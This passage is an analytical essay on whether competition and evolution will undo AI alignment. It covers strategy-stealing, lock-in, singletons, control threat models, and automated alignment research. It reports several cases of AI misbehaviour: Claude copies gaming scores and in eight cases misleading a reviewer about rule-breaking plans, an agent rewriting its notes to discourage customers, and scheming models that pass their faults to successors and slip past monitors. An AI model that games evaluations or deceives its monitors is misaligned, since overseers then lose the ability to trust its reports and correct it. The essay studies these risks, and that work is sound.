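The race would also end, because the universe is expanding and most galaxies are already too far away for any probe to reach. If there were always more galaxies to reach, even a difference of a trillionth would eventually decide the contest. Few humans would stick to a plan for billions of years, but engineers could build machines that would, and the machines could compare copies of their instructions to catch errors.

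*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies the general idea to AI. The name comes from mathematics. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts you, so the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use it. Christiano similarly assumes that a group of people with their own AI can use any strategy that an AI with bad goals and equal resources uses to gain influence, and decide later what to do with that influence.

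If such an AI controlled 1 per cent of the world's resources and people controlled the rest, people could divide into 99 groups, each with 1 per cent. If each group copied the AI's strategy, none should expect to do worse than the AI, so people should expect to keep about 99 per cent, and they might keep more if the groups worked together.

### What copying requires

This reply depends on alignment. People can't copy a strategy that requires very clever planning unless they have AI systems that will plan just as cleverly for them, and Christiano names the difficulty of alignment as one way his assumption could fail. So the evolution objection is wrong if it implies that alignment never makes a lasting difference. If people hold most of the world's resources when powerful AI arrives, alignment might be what lets them keep those resources.

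He names other exceptions. Human bodies are fragile, so an AI could threaten to kill everyone, while people might have no equivalent threat. People also care about the next few years and will spend some of their resources on them. He thinks this gives an AI that cares only about the distant future a one-time advantage at the start but doesn't change the contest afterwards. In a comment he adds that people may hand their resources to an AI that seemed like a good idea at the time, in which case their values would lose influence even though nobody had outcompeted them.

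One commenter argues that an AI that respects its user's present wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, which a rival AI can exploit. An AI that overrides those mistakes may be competitive, but then the user is no longer really in charge. Christiano answers that he means a wish like "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control". That is a sensible instruction, but carrying it out might require strategies the user could never understand, so the user would have to trust the AI's judgement of what counts as remaining in control. Knowing that the AI is trying to help doesn't tell us how well this would work.

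Waiting also works only if the values last until the wait is over. Someone who plans to make money for twenty years and then give it all away may by then want to keep it. Copying errors are easy to prevent in a machine, but Bostrom points out that learning and growth can change what somebody wants even when every copy is perfect. A society could prevent this by forbidding all experiment, but he thinks such an unchanging world would be bad in itself. Somebody also has to decide when the competition is over, because a group that always sees one more rival will never start using its resources for what it values.

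### Locusts

Carlsmith uses "locusts" for beings that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An AI that wants paperclips is an easier rival, because it needs some resources left to make them from. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy would let you reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Neither you nor the paperclip-maker wants to do that, so you can agree not to. A locust would willingly burn the galaxy, so it has no reason to join that agreement.

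It isn't obvious why anybody would create a locust, since sending out the first probes would take a huge effort and few people would make it just to spread nothing in particular. Carlsmith answers that selection may gradually push in that direction. Beings that want power for some further purpose sometimes have to stop gathering it and use it, while those that have come to want power for its own sake can keep gathering more. Something like this already happens in companies founded to make a particular thing that now exist mainly to make money.

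Carlsmith admits that the example is a bit of a cheat, because he searched through every possible set of values for the one that would be hardest to compete with, and real competition may never produce it. Much also depends on whether a galaxy is easier to defend than to attack. A commenter on the talk puts the chance at about 80 per cent that whoever gets to resources first can defend them easily, and concludes that doing nothing about locusts would lose about a fifth of the future's value. Carlsmith says people keep telling him they are confident about this, but he is less sure. His doubt seems reasonable, since no one has ever fought an interstellar war.

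A world of locusts might still contain something of value. Locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be very intelligent. Any mind that can model itself may be conscious, in which case competition couldn't remove consciousness without removing intelligence too. Carlsmith is more doubtful about love. Competition may reward cooperation with useful partners, but it gives nobody a reason to be kind to the weak. He thinks we shouldn't just let such a world happen, because it could plausibly be really bad.

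### Values that can't wait

Locusts are an unusual case, but many ordinary values also can't be put off until a competition is over. Carlsmith mentions moral rules against lying, cheating and stealing, as well as strategies that cause suffering along the way and the need to protect frail human beings. A wonderful million years can make up for a harsh century if you care about the total amount of happiness in the universe, but not if you think it is wrong to treat people in certain ways. He observes that the strategy-stealing idea comes from people who judge actions by their results, and it works best for them.

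Consent is a simple example. One company asks each patient before training its AI on their medical records, and its rival takes the records without asking. The first company could copy its rival and pay every patient generously ten years later. The payment might make up for any harm, but the patients still wouldn't have consented.

The safety of living people can't wait either, though it may cost less than it seems. A fixed cost is much less of a handicap than one that grows with everything else. Suppose the group with 99 per cent grows at 10 per cent a year, but spends the equivalent of 1 per cent of its original resources at the end of each year on keeping people safe and fed. Its share never falls below about 98.9 per cent, even if it pays for ever, because the payment becomes tiny relative to its wealth. Feeding eight billion people would be a fixed cost. Defending them against a rival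 who threatens to kill them might not be, because the rival could keep finding new ways to attack.

Refusing to hand over decisions takes more labor, because the number of decisions to check grows with the amount of work. Anthropic's figures for its automatic monitor imply that its agents took about a billion actions on one platform in August 2026. If a person spent ten seconds checking each one, the company would need about 17,000 people working full time. If only one action in ten thousand mattered enough for a person to check, and each check took ten minutes, about a hundred people could do it. Keeping people in charge of the important decisions is therefore feasible as long as somebody can tell which ones are important. That judgment is itself an important decision, so a company that leaves it to an AI has not kept people in charge of all of them.

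Thinking before acting is also hard to postpone. People who stop to ask whether a strategy is wrong, or what they really want from the future, will launch their probes later than people who don't. Carlsmith counts this as a possible advantage for the careless, even when they are making mistakes by their own standards.

### What good behaviour costs now

According to Carlsmith, AI developers today can face costs (an "alignment tax") either because it is hard to make an AI pursue a particular value at all or because the value itself rules out something profitable. Technical research can reduce the first kind of cost, but it can't do much about the second. A company whose AI won't lie to customers will lose the sales that depend on lying, however well its engineers understand the AI.

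Some safeguards have quickly become cheaper to run. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that filters against dangerous requests made a model about 24 per cent more expensive to run and led it to refuse about four more requests in every thousand. In January 2026 it described newer filters that added only about 1 per cent to the cost. This is good evidence that a careful developer needn't stay far behind its competitors for long, at least when the danger is specific enough for a filter to detect.

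Delays are harder to interpret. Anthropic made no changes to its training environments for a month in April 2026. The pause delayed some work, but it also uncovered faults that would have made the next model worse, so Anthropic may have lost nothing overall. OpenAI, by contrast, clearly gave something up when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

These examples probably understate how much safety measures can set a company back, because companies are more likely to choose measures that don't set them back much. Anthropic's promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did could have been a far greater disadvantage, and the company dropped it before having to pause. Bostrom had described this pattern in general terms, writing that those who expect to be overtaken may cut back on what they value before anyone overtakes them. A mistaken forecast can therefore be enough to start value erosion.

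### Limiting the competition

If some good values are a handicap, people can either accept the loss or change the rules to remove the handicap. Bostrom favours changing the rules. He thinks preventing ruthless competitors from arising is hopeless as a complete solution, since some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Banning uploads that outsource their minds would also be wasteful, because outsourcing is often the most efficient way to get work done. He would rather tax outsourcing and use the money to support those who still live full lives.

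In the earlier illustration, a tax that cut the faster group's growth by about half a percentage point a year, and a subsidy that raised the slower group's growth by the same amount, would let both grow at about 9.5 per cent. The slower group, which pays for its values as it goes along, would then keep its 99 per cent share for ever. But when it owns nearly everything, a tax on its small rival would raise far too little to fund the subsidy. It would instead have to hold the rival's growth down to 9 per cent, which is easier while the rival is small. A country that did this alone would fall behind countries that didn't, so Bostrom concludes that only a single order without outside rivals could keep it up.

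Carlsmith also thinks the best futures would require restraining competition a good deal, at least from anything like locusts. People might forbid creating beings with such values, or limit military build-up and expansion into space. This frightens him, and reminds him of Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. An authority meant to stop locusts might also stop people from learning or trying anything new, and the authority people get may be much worse than the one they had in mind.

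Someone in Carlsmith's audience said this sounded like how liberal democracies have treated capitalism, allowing competition but limiting it in particular places. Carlsmith replied that his view was close to that, and that the truth is sometimes boring. But a government that wanted to protect good values from AI companies or other governments would need to be stronger than them and care more about those values than about staying ahead.

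## Whether long-run evolution could be stopped

A government strong enough to protect good values from every rival might also be able to prevent new rivals from arising. Somebody could then control how AI and its developers evolve, so the main premise of the evolution objection would be false. Nobody has managed anything like this before. Nazi Germany, for example, lasted twelve years, though Hitler said it would last a thousand.

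Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove the usual reasons regimes fall. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. A world government would have no foreign armies to fear. Human leaders die and their successors want something else, but AI systems needn't age. AI soldiers that shared the regime's aims would have no reason to rebel. New technology favours new values, as farming favoured hierarchy, but no invention is likely to help a powerless group enough to defeat an institution that already controls nearly everything.

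"AGI and Lock-in" concludes that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. It doesn't claim that anyone is likely to build them.

Lock-in, as they define it, happens when the long-run outcome of some feature of the world goes from uncertain to much more predictable. Examples include human extinction and a future in which many groups have left for different parts of space and can never coordinate again. Uncontrolled competition could therefore be permanent too, so choosing not to lock anything in doesn't guarantee that the future stays open.

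### Keeping a goal unchanged

Writing preserves people's words, but nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think of gene editing. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind that understood the institution's goal and could answer questions about new cases. Since the mind would be digital, the institution could also correct errors in copies of it.

Suppose it keeps three copies in different places, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming corrupted in any year. Once a year the institution compares them and replaces any copy that differs from the other two. This fails only if at least two copies go wrong in the same year. If p is one in a million, the chance of that is

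3p²(1 − p) + p³

or about three in a trillion. Over a million years, the risk adds up to about three in a million. A single copy would have a 63 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in that time.

Most of the protection comes from the yearly comparison. If nobody compared the three copies for a million years, there would be a 69 per cent chance that at least two were corrupted, so the three together would be slightly less reliable than a single copy.

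The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A one-in-a-billion chance each year that a faulty update ruins all three at once would be over 300 times the chance of two separate failures. Storing copies on different continents protects them from earthquakes, but not from someone with the authority to change them all.

It also assumes that a goal means the same thing for ever. An institution might store the instruction "preserve democracy" perfectly and still have to decide whether an upload that makes a million copies of itself the day before an election gets a million extra votes. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting up several fresh copies of the original mind, explaining the situation to each in a different way, and letting them discuss it. If they still can't agree, the institution could choose something safe and avoid such questions in future. It could even keep a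 confused goal for ever by stopping people from doing philosophy or halting technological progress.

Perfect copying doesn't stop evolution if AI systems change as they learn. The email agent's notes about discouraging customers evolved without copying errors, because the agent rewrote them deliberately. Finnveden and colleagues would deal with such changes by frequently resetting AI systems to a thoroughly tested version, and having other systems supervise those that need to remember more. They are less sure of this part of their argument. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift.

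All of this depends on somebody being able to align AI. Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version of the problem would be enough, because the AI would need only roughly human abilities and wouldn't have to compete with less careful systems, which a dominant institution could ban. If nobody solves even this version, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge. Alignment may therefore be necessary for controlling the process for long, though it isn't sufficient.

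### A single decision-maker

Error correction also can't protect a goal from a rival powerful enough to destroy every copy. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a world order without such rivals. He calls it a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory, such as taxes. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that people hardly noticed. Even a moral code could count if everyone followed it and treated anyone who broke it worse. But a world government wouldn't be a singleton if independent space colonies could challenge it.

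A singleton has no rivals, so it would end selection between powers at the top. Companies and AI systems could still compete within it, but it could change which of them succeed, for example by taxing those that deceive people. Like a breeder with no competitors, it could select for the traits it wanted without losing out to a rival that selected for more profitable ones.

Keeping that position might require a lot of surveillance. In 2022, renting about as much computing power as a human brain uses cost very roughly $10 an hour. At that price, having an AI watch each of eight billion people all day would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times world economic output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the same surveillance would cost less than a tenth of today's output. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could probably manage with much less surveillance, perhaps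 watching only for weapons of mass destruction, serious rivals and unauthorised departures into space.

Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. He points to a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to city-states, nations and international organisations. But political units also break up. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires collapsed.

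A better argument is that a world which might enter some permanent state will probably do so if it lasts long enough. If the chance is 1 per cent each century, the chance of avoiding every such state for 100,000 years is only about one in 23,000. The evolution objection rests on similar reasoning, that any arrangement for controlling a stronger party eventually breaks down. But a balance between competitors could also break down, leaving one of them in charge for good. Whether control or competition lasts longer depends on which one's yearly chance of ending can be brought close to zero.

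### Whether a singleton would hold together

A December 2023 essay in the magazine Palladium argues that no singleton could stay united. Values depend on assumptions about the world, and a singleton that succeeds will change the world until those assumptions no longer hold. The essayist thinks this has happened to the American idea of liberty, which was much clearer in the eighteenth century. A singleton also has to divide its work, and its armies, cities and industries will have conflicting interests even if they agree on ultimate values. Without an outside enemy, they have little reason to cooperate, so they eventually fight, and war destroys any values that don't help to win it.

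On this view, selection never ends, and nobody can align AI permanently. The essayist doesn't think this is simply bad, because the process that created us and everything we value may itself be good.

Japan's history seems to count against the claim that unity needs an outside enemy. The Tokugawa shoguns kept the country largely at peace for more than two centuries while limiting contact with foreigners, and Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns. But the shogunate fell fifteen years after an American fleet arrived in 1853, and its two centuries of peace were very short compared with a million years.

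Human institutions also divide partly because their members bring their own ambitions. A general may want a bigger army to advance his career, a motive an AI general need not have. Copies of one AI might still develop conflicting interests, which could make permanent unity impossible, but we can't learn from the history of human armies whether they would.

The essayist also appeals to Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that a consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ran into related obstacles when they tried to design an AI that could prove it would keep its values as it changed itself. But a system can be reliable without proving that it is. Accountants relied on arithmetic for centuries without a proof that it was consistent. The tests and majority votes that Finnveden and colleagues propose don't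 require such a proof either. However, they can only make failure unlikely, and even a small yearly risk adds up over millions of years.

The essay therefore gives good reasons to doubt that a singleton would last forever. But a singleton that lasted ten thousand years would still have controlled evolution for about as long as people have farmed.

### What machines need

Remmelt Ellen and his mentor Forrest Landry have a more physical reason for thinking that control must fail. Their argument concerns AI that no longer needs people, because its machines run the mines, power stations and factories that produce their own replacements. They call it "substrate-needs convergence", and it has six steps:

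1. Parts wear out, so the machinery has to keep making new ones, and its hardware and software change over time.
2. Some parts affect their surroundings in ways that help more parts like them to exist.
3. Those parts become more common, whether or not any AI wants them to.
4. Hardware needs different conditions from human bodies. Chips work without oxygen, for example, and making them involves extreme heat and toxic chemicals.
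5. A control system can detect and correct only a small fraction of the effects that its parts have, whereas selection can act on all of them.
6. The machinery therefore ends up making the Earth uninhabitable for humans, however well people aligned it at first.

Landry estimates that machine evolution would cause extinction throughout the ecosystem in less than 500 years, contrary to the obvious objection that evolution is too slow to matter. Machines can replace their parts within months, copy software almost perfectly and put existing abilities to new uses, so they wouldn't have to start from scratch as life did.

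But speed isn't enough without heredity. A chip that happens to warm its surroundings doesn't make more chips. A factory makes them from a design, and the warmth won't affect the next batch unless it somehow changes the design. Like Yudkowsky's stars, a chip that lasts longer passes nothing on. Software that rewrites itself can pass on its changes much more easily, so the argument is more convincing for software than for hardware.

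Another reply is that an aligned singleton would see the danger and prevent it. If it wanted humans to live, it could design successors that kept this aim, and it could decide what happened to the Earth instead of leaving that to selection. Ellen answers that no system, however intelligent, can foresee everything its own parts will do. Error correction can ensure that a program is copied exactly, but not that the program is harmless in a new situation. And if the system removes the harmful variants it detects, the undetected ones can still spread.

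One critic compares the restraint that machines would need to the Hindu tradition of not eating cows, which has lasted for thousands of years although beef is useful food. Ellen replies that thousands of years is a short time in evolutionary terms, that cows need much the same environment as humans do, and that virtually every machine would have to show such restraint. The critic still thinks the argument shows at most that control would be very difficult in practice, not logically impossible.

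The critic's conclusion seems right, because controlling something doesn't require tracking all its effects. The cells in your body also vary and multiply, and a cell that divides without restraint leaves more descendants than its neighbours, which leads to cancer. Your body doesn't track everything its trillions of cells do, yet it usually keeps such cells in check for decades. Elephants have far more cells than we do and don't get more cancer. Children also don't normally inherit their parents' tumours, because each child starts from a single cell. An institution might similarly reset its AI from a stored original.

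The comparison also partly supports Ellen and Landry. Cancer causes about one in six human deaths, and Tasmanian devils get one that spreads through bites, so it outlives the animal it started in. A self-sufficient AI would have to prevent failures like these for as long as there were humans to protect.

If Ellen and Landry are right, nobody should build self-sufficient AI at all. But if people could agree never to build it and keep to that agreement, they would control the process. The argument therefore supports only the claim that nobody could regain control once such AI exists.

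### What stopping evolution would cost

Suppose stopping evolution is possible. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, police and army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, that regime could have lasted indefinitely. A future dictator might not need to spy on people, because he could design citizens who liked him.

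Well-meaning people could also do permanent damage. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend partly on new generations who don't simply accept their elders' views. If people could choose the values of their children and their AI systems, they might lose this source of progress without intending to. If Parliament had made Britain's laws permanent in 1800, slavery would have stayed legal in the colonies, and most men and all women still couldn't vote in parliamentary elections.

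Bostrom says that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and points out that a bad one would escape the pressures that can correct a bad state. Other countries can overtake or invade a bad state, and its people can leave or learn from how others live. Many East Germans watched West German television, and in 1989 tens of thousands left through Hungary and Czechoslovakia. People in a world state would have no other country to learn from or leave for.

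A good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies for this reason. Similarly, Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. That would fix how decisions are made, but not the decisions themselves. The institution would still have to fix some important things, including whether AI systems can vote and who may interpret the rules.

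### Agreements that expire

MacAskill doesn't think humanity has to choose between settling everything and letting everything drift. He argues that history's constant flux doesn't mean the effects of what we do now will wash out, as some people expect, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. He uses "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily have turned out differently, last for a large part of civilisation's future, and change how good we should expect that future to be.

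He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the value of the future, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes differ, and removing a third of it would reduce their typical spread, the standard deviation, by only about 18 per cent. Most of what matters would therefore remain undecided. This is his own estimate of something nobody can measure. Holden Karnofsky had made lock-in part of his case that this could be the most important century, but he wrote in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his main treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy".

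In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, an international project to build a satellite network, began in the 1960s under interim agreements, which made other countries more willing to join an American-led project. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later and took four years.

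AI could make calendar years a poor way to limit how long laws last. If AI brought a century of technological change in ten years, a law with a 20-year limit would last through two centuries' worth of change. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after the world's computers had performed a certain amount of computation.

Renewal can also become a formality. Britain's income tax expires every April unless Parliament renews it, and since 1842 Parliament always has. That does little harm while voters can replace Parliament. It would be more worrying if the people deciding whether to renew an institution's powers depended on that institution for their safety and income.

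MacAskill would also like to delay the settlement of space. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that settled space first could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. Countries could agree now on limits that would take effect only once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. They might accept these limits easily while most of them doubt that the space economy will grow that large soon.

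Governments might also use AI to enforce agreements without giving one government control of the world. Two countries could build an AI whose goal was to uphold a treaty, and they could design their military and police AI systems to obey that AI. Each country would need to be able to inspect the other's systems. In the earlier case of two governments deciding whether to hand their armies over to AI, such a treaty could keep people in command on both sides even if the governments faced the choice only once. But if every country joined and none could leave, the arrangement might itself be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense.

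A narrower measure would be to control copying. Governments would only have to agree that no system may copy itself or acquire computers without permission, not on what AI should value. That could keep AI in the breeder scenario while allowing different breeders to want different things.

An expiry date suits a ban on releasing self-copying AI badly. The parties to an agreement to share satellites can negotiate another one if it lapses, but if this ban lapsed for a month, there might be copies that nobody could find. It would be safer to make the ban permanent and let only the enforcers' powers expire. Somebody would then have to renew those powers each time, because a ban without enforcement might be broken, as the Biological Weapons Convention was.

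The enforcers would also need enough power to stop any company or government that broke the ban, and they could misuse that power. MacAskill has a similar worry about a single project leading the development of superintelligence. He would prefer a leading country with power spread across several companies, a coalition of democracies that keep one another in check, or a project that includes the whole world. Each of these would leave several parties able to refuse to renew the enforcers' powers, but also able to break the ban.

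## The case for working on alignment first, and the frames proposed instead

Any agreement to restrain AI needs inspectors, and once AI does most of the world's work, AI systems will have to do much of the inspecting. If those systems secretly favour the companies they inspect, the agreement is worth little. That is one reason for thinking that people should work on alignment before anything else. The whole argument goes roughly like this:

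1. A powerful misaligned AI could end human influence before slower changes have done much harm.
2. Any attempt to steer the long run will rely on AI systems, so people need systems they can trust.
3. Aligned systems can help to align their successors, and can help people to coordinate.
4. Alignment offers problems that people can work on now.
5. So people should work on alignment first.

Someone can accept the case for working on alignment first and still agree that alignment is not enough. The claim that alignment comes first is also ambiguous. It may mean that nothing else will work unless alignment does, or that the next researcher should work on alignment. The second doesn't follow from the first, because if alignment were nearly solved, the next researcher should work on whatever else is needed.

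### Which danger comes first

If a misaligned AI killed everyone in the 2030s, it wouldn't matter how competition between AI companies would have turned out in the 2100s. Extinction is also permanent, whereas people who are losing influence may still win it back.

A dispute among philosophers bears on this premise. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe four main ways for humanity to survive the development of AI. AI might never become extremely powerful, humanity might ban the research, the AIs' own goals might keep them from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. They see serious difficulties with all four. Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, replies to their objections to the hope that AIs will have harmless goals. (This is a broader kind of alignment than doing what a principal wants.)

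One objection is that AI systems built to serve some people will come into serious conflict with others. Svarc answers that nation-states do too, and that such conflict doesn't by itself show that AIs will destroy humanity. Another objection is that power helps with almost any goal, so AIs will seek it at our expense. But this leaves open how much power an AI would seek and what it would give up to get it. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but getting more isn't always best for him. Svarc also looks at the cited examples of training that went wrong. In one, a model asked an unnecessary question before doing a sum, which is very different from wanting to kill anyone.

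These replies make it easier to hope that alignment will succeed, but they don't show that it should come first. They also count slightly against the first premise, because a misaligned AI is less of an emergency if powerful AIs probably won't destroy humanity when their goals conflict with ours.

Svarc also discusses selection, and expects much stronger incentives against building AIs that want to destroy humanity than against building indifferent ones. That seems right when buyers can tell the two apart. But the evolution objection doesn't depend on any AI wanting to destroy us, because people could lose their influence to systems that obey.

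A better objection to the first premise is that slower changes could remove people's will or power to prevent the sudden disaster. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes one such change. AI companies are handing over to AI agents the work of doing research, reviewing it, and deciding what to do next. By November 2026 Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 days of agent work for every day of human work. People review very little of what the agents do, though they still set the broad direction and decide whether to release a model.

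The more of the research AI does, the greater the pressure to hand over the rest. If AI did its share instantly, automating half of the research would make it twice as fast, automating 90 per cent would make it ten times as fast, and automating 95 per cent would make it twenty times as fast. Anthropic reports that about 80 per cent of the time in Claude's sessions is spent waiting for human input. A company that keeps people involved therefore gives up more and more speed as automation advances, and its rivals may not.

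Pistillo and colleagues fear that a company will eventually hand its research to an agent it doesn't know is misaligned. The slow change would then cause the sudden disaster. A company might have an excellent method for aligning its next model, but if its staff hadn't checked an experiment for three years, nobody there could tell whether the agents had used the method. The first premise is a good reason to work on alignment, but not to leave the slower changes until later.

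### Trustworthy AI and the speed of adoption

The second premise is too strong. Limits on copying AI systems and agreements to slow development depend mainly on records, inspections and counting chips, which people can manage without trusting any AI. The premise is more convincing about later attempts at steering, when AI systems write the records, guard the data centres and advise the governments. An honest inspector can't do much if every document she reads comes from a system trying to mislead her.

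However, making AI more trustworthy also makes it more useful, so companies will adopt it faster. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Critch and another AI researcher, David Krueger, argues that if somebody works out how one person can effectively delegate to one powerful AI, other people will want a share in controlling it, its makers will want to sell copies, and rivals will want to build their own. Success with one system therefore leads quickly to a world with many systems and many principals, which alignment research has mostly not studied.

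They compare this to half of humanity suddenly becoming able to think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might improve enormously, but pollution might rise too fast for anyone to stop it, and more people might try to seize power. A small version of the problem occurred on 6 May 2010, when trading programs working for competing investors helped cause a plunge in American share prices that lasted about half an hour.

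OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the worry is realistic. If the company had known how to keep the model within its authority, it would presumably have released it in October, so misalignment slowed adoption.

It would be reckless to rely on this, though, because misalignment delays a product only when tests reveal it. The most dangerous kind, which a system conceals, causes no delay. The objection is stronger against some kinds of alignment research than others. Training that makes an agent follow instructions more smoothly will mostly help to sell it. People who worry about speed should prefer to fund tests for hidden faults, which may sometimes give a company a reason not to sell the agent.

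### Claude as an alignment researcher

Companies are already using AI to build its successors, so alignment research may have to speed up to keep pace. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether language models could help to align themselves. Carlsmith defends the idea in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He thinks AI could do a huge amount of the experimental work, such as testing ways to supervise other AI systems. He mainly worries that people won't be able to evaluate the results and that the AIs may be scheming, or secretly pursuing their own aims.

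There is now some evidence. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it, and report that the agents did better than human researchers. A broader test followed in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten faults that models commonly have, including flattery, deception, power seeking and making things up. (Some of these are alignment failures only in a broad sense, since a model that makes things up may be doing its best.)

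For each fault, they took a small model that anyone can download and set five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to work on it:

1. Other agents first surveyed the published research.
2. Each copy of Claude proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it.
3. A monitor, which was also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by using test questions as training data or imitating a stronger model.
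4. Claude trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the result and posted it where all five copies could see it, and they tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap to 1. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of scores on three to five tests, so a method that did very well on most of them but made no improvement on one scored zero overall. They also excluded methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

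Claude found methods that worked for each of the ten faults. In every case the leading method also improved the model's score on a test Claude had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also nearly always did better than no training in multi-turn conversations where an automated auditor called Petri tried to provoke bad behaviour.

Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that Claude closed 85 per cent of the gap and the people closed 20 per cent. Starting Claude off with a human idea didn't help. Claude cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a person.

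The contest favored Claude, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had to submit an idea without seeing how it did, while Claude could keep trying. Claude's figure was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. If 150 methods all had a true score of 0.5 and their measured scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05, the top one would typically score about 0.63.

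Another experiment comes closer to the third premise. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65 per cent on Petri's audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full training. This is impressive, but the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet was trying to raise the model's score on this kind of audit.

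Chen and colleagues' monitoring caught automated researchers cheating in 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, Claude resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods they reported came from a detected case of cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8 also confirmed which suspicious cases were really cheating, so a trick that fooled one copy might well have fooled another.

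The version on Anthropic's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The narrower title is more accurate, because people had already worked out how to measure all ten faults. Chen and colleagues say that Claude would have no measure to improve for faults nobody has thought to test for, and that some faults may appear only when an agent has been working for days. They also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. That is the most important gap for the evolution objection, which is that later pressures will undo alignment.

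### From one generation to the next

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why success with measurable faults may not carry over to the faults that matter most. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people judge whether the next is scheming. If the new generation looks safe enough, people put it to work, and it helps judge the one after.

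The plan could fail even if none of the AIs is scheming. Some research tasks are crisp, meaning experts can agree on whether an answer is right, as with proving a theorem. Others are fuzzy, like deciding what a model's good behaviour in a test implies about its behaviour when it has real power. People judge many fuzzy questions badly, and an AI that learns from their approval will get better at producing answers that look right to them. Its remaining mistakes will be the ones people are least likely to notice.

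Some of those mistakes may be very different from the ones humans make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can tell that it is a test. That mistake is easy to spot, but models can also pick up clues that no human reviewer would think to check for.

Adding up the evidence is another fuzzy task. Suppose ten tests each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that all ten share a false assumption that makes them miss it, the chance is at least one in a hundred. A thousand automated studies run by copies of one model could provide much less evidence than they seem to, because the copies share their training and many of their blind spots.

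Other sciences recover from shared mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an "aether", but the mistake endangered nobody, and later experiments and theory corrected it. A mistake about whether an AI is safe could put a misaligned system in charge of the research that would have exposed the mistake. Pistillo and colleagues call the result a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation of AI passes its faults to a more capable successor. They report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

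None of this shows that AI can't help to align its successors, and it evidently can help with measurable faults. But people have to establish again whether they can trust each new generation, and even a small risk at each handover adds up unless it keeps falling. Defenders of alignment expect the risk to fall, since each generation can help to make the next handover safer. Bowkis and colleagues argue that it could rise, because more capable systems produce work that is harder for people to check.

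Nor is alignment enough for the coordination that the third premise promises, because even good advisers can't enforce the agreements they propose.

### Problems that people can work on now

Alignment research has an advantage because researchers can test their ideas, which makes progress more likely. A researcher with a new idea for reducing a model's flattery can often find out within a day whether it works, but nobody can rerun the last ten years of competition between AI companies with one rule changed.

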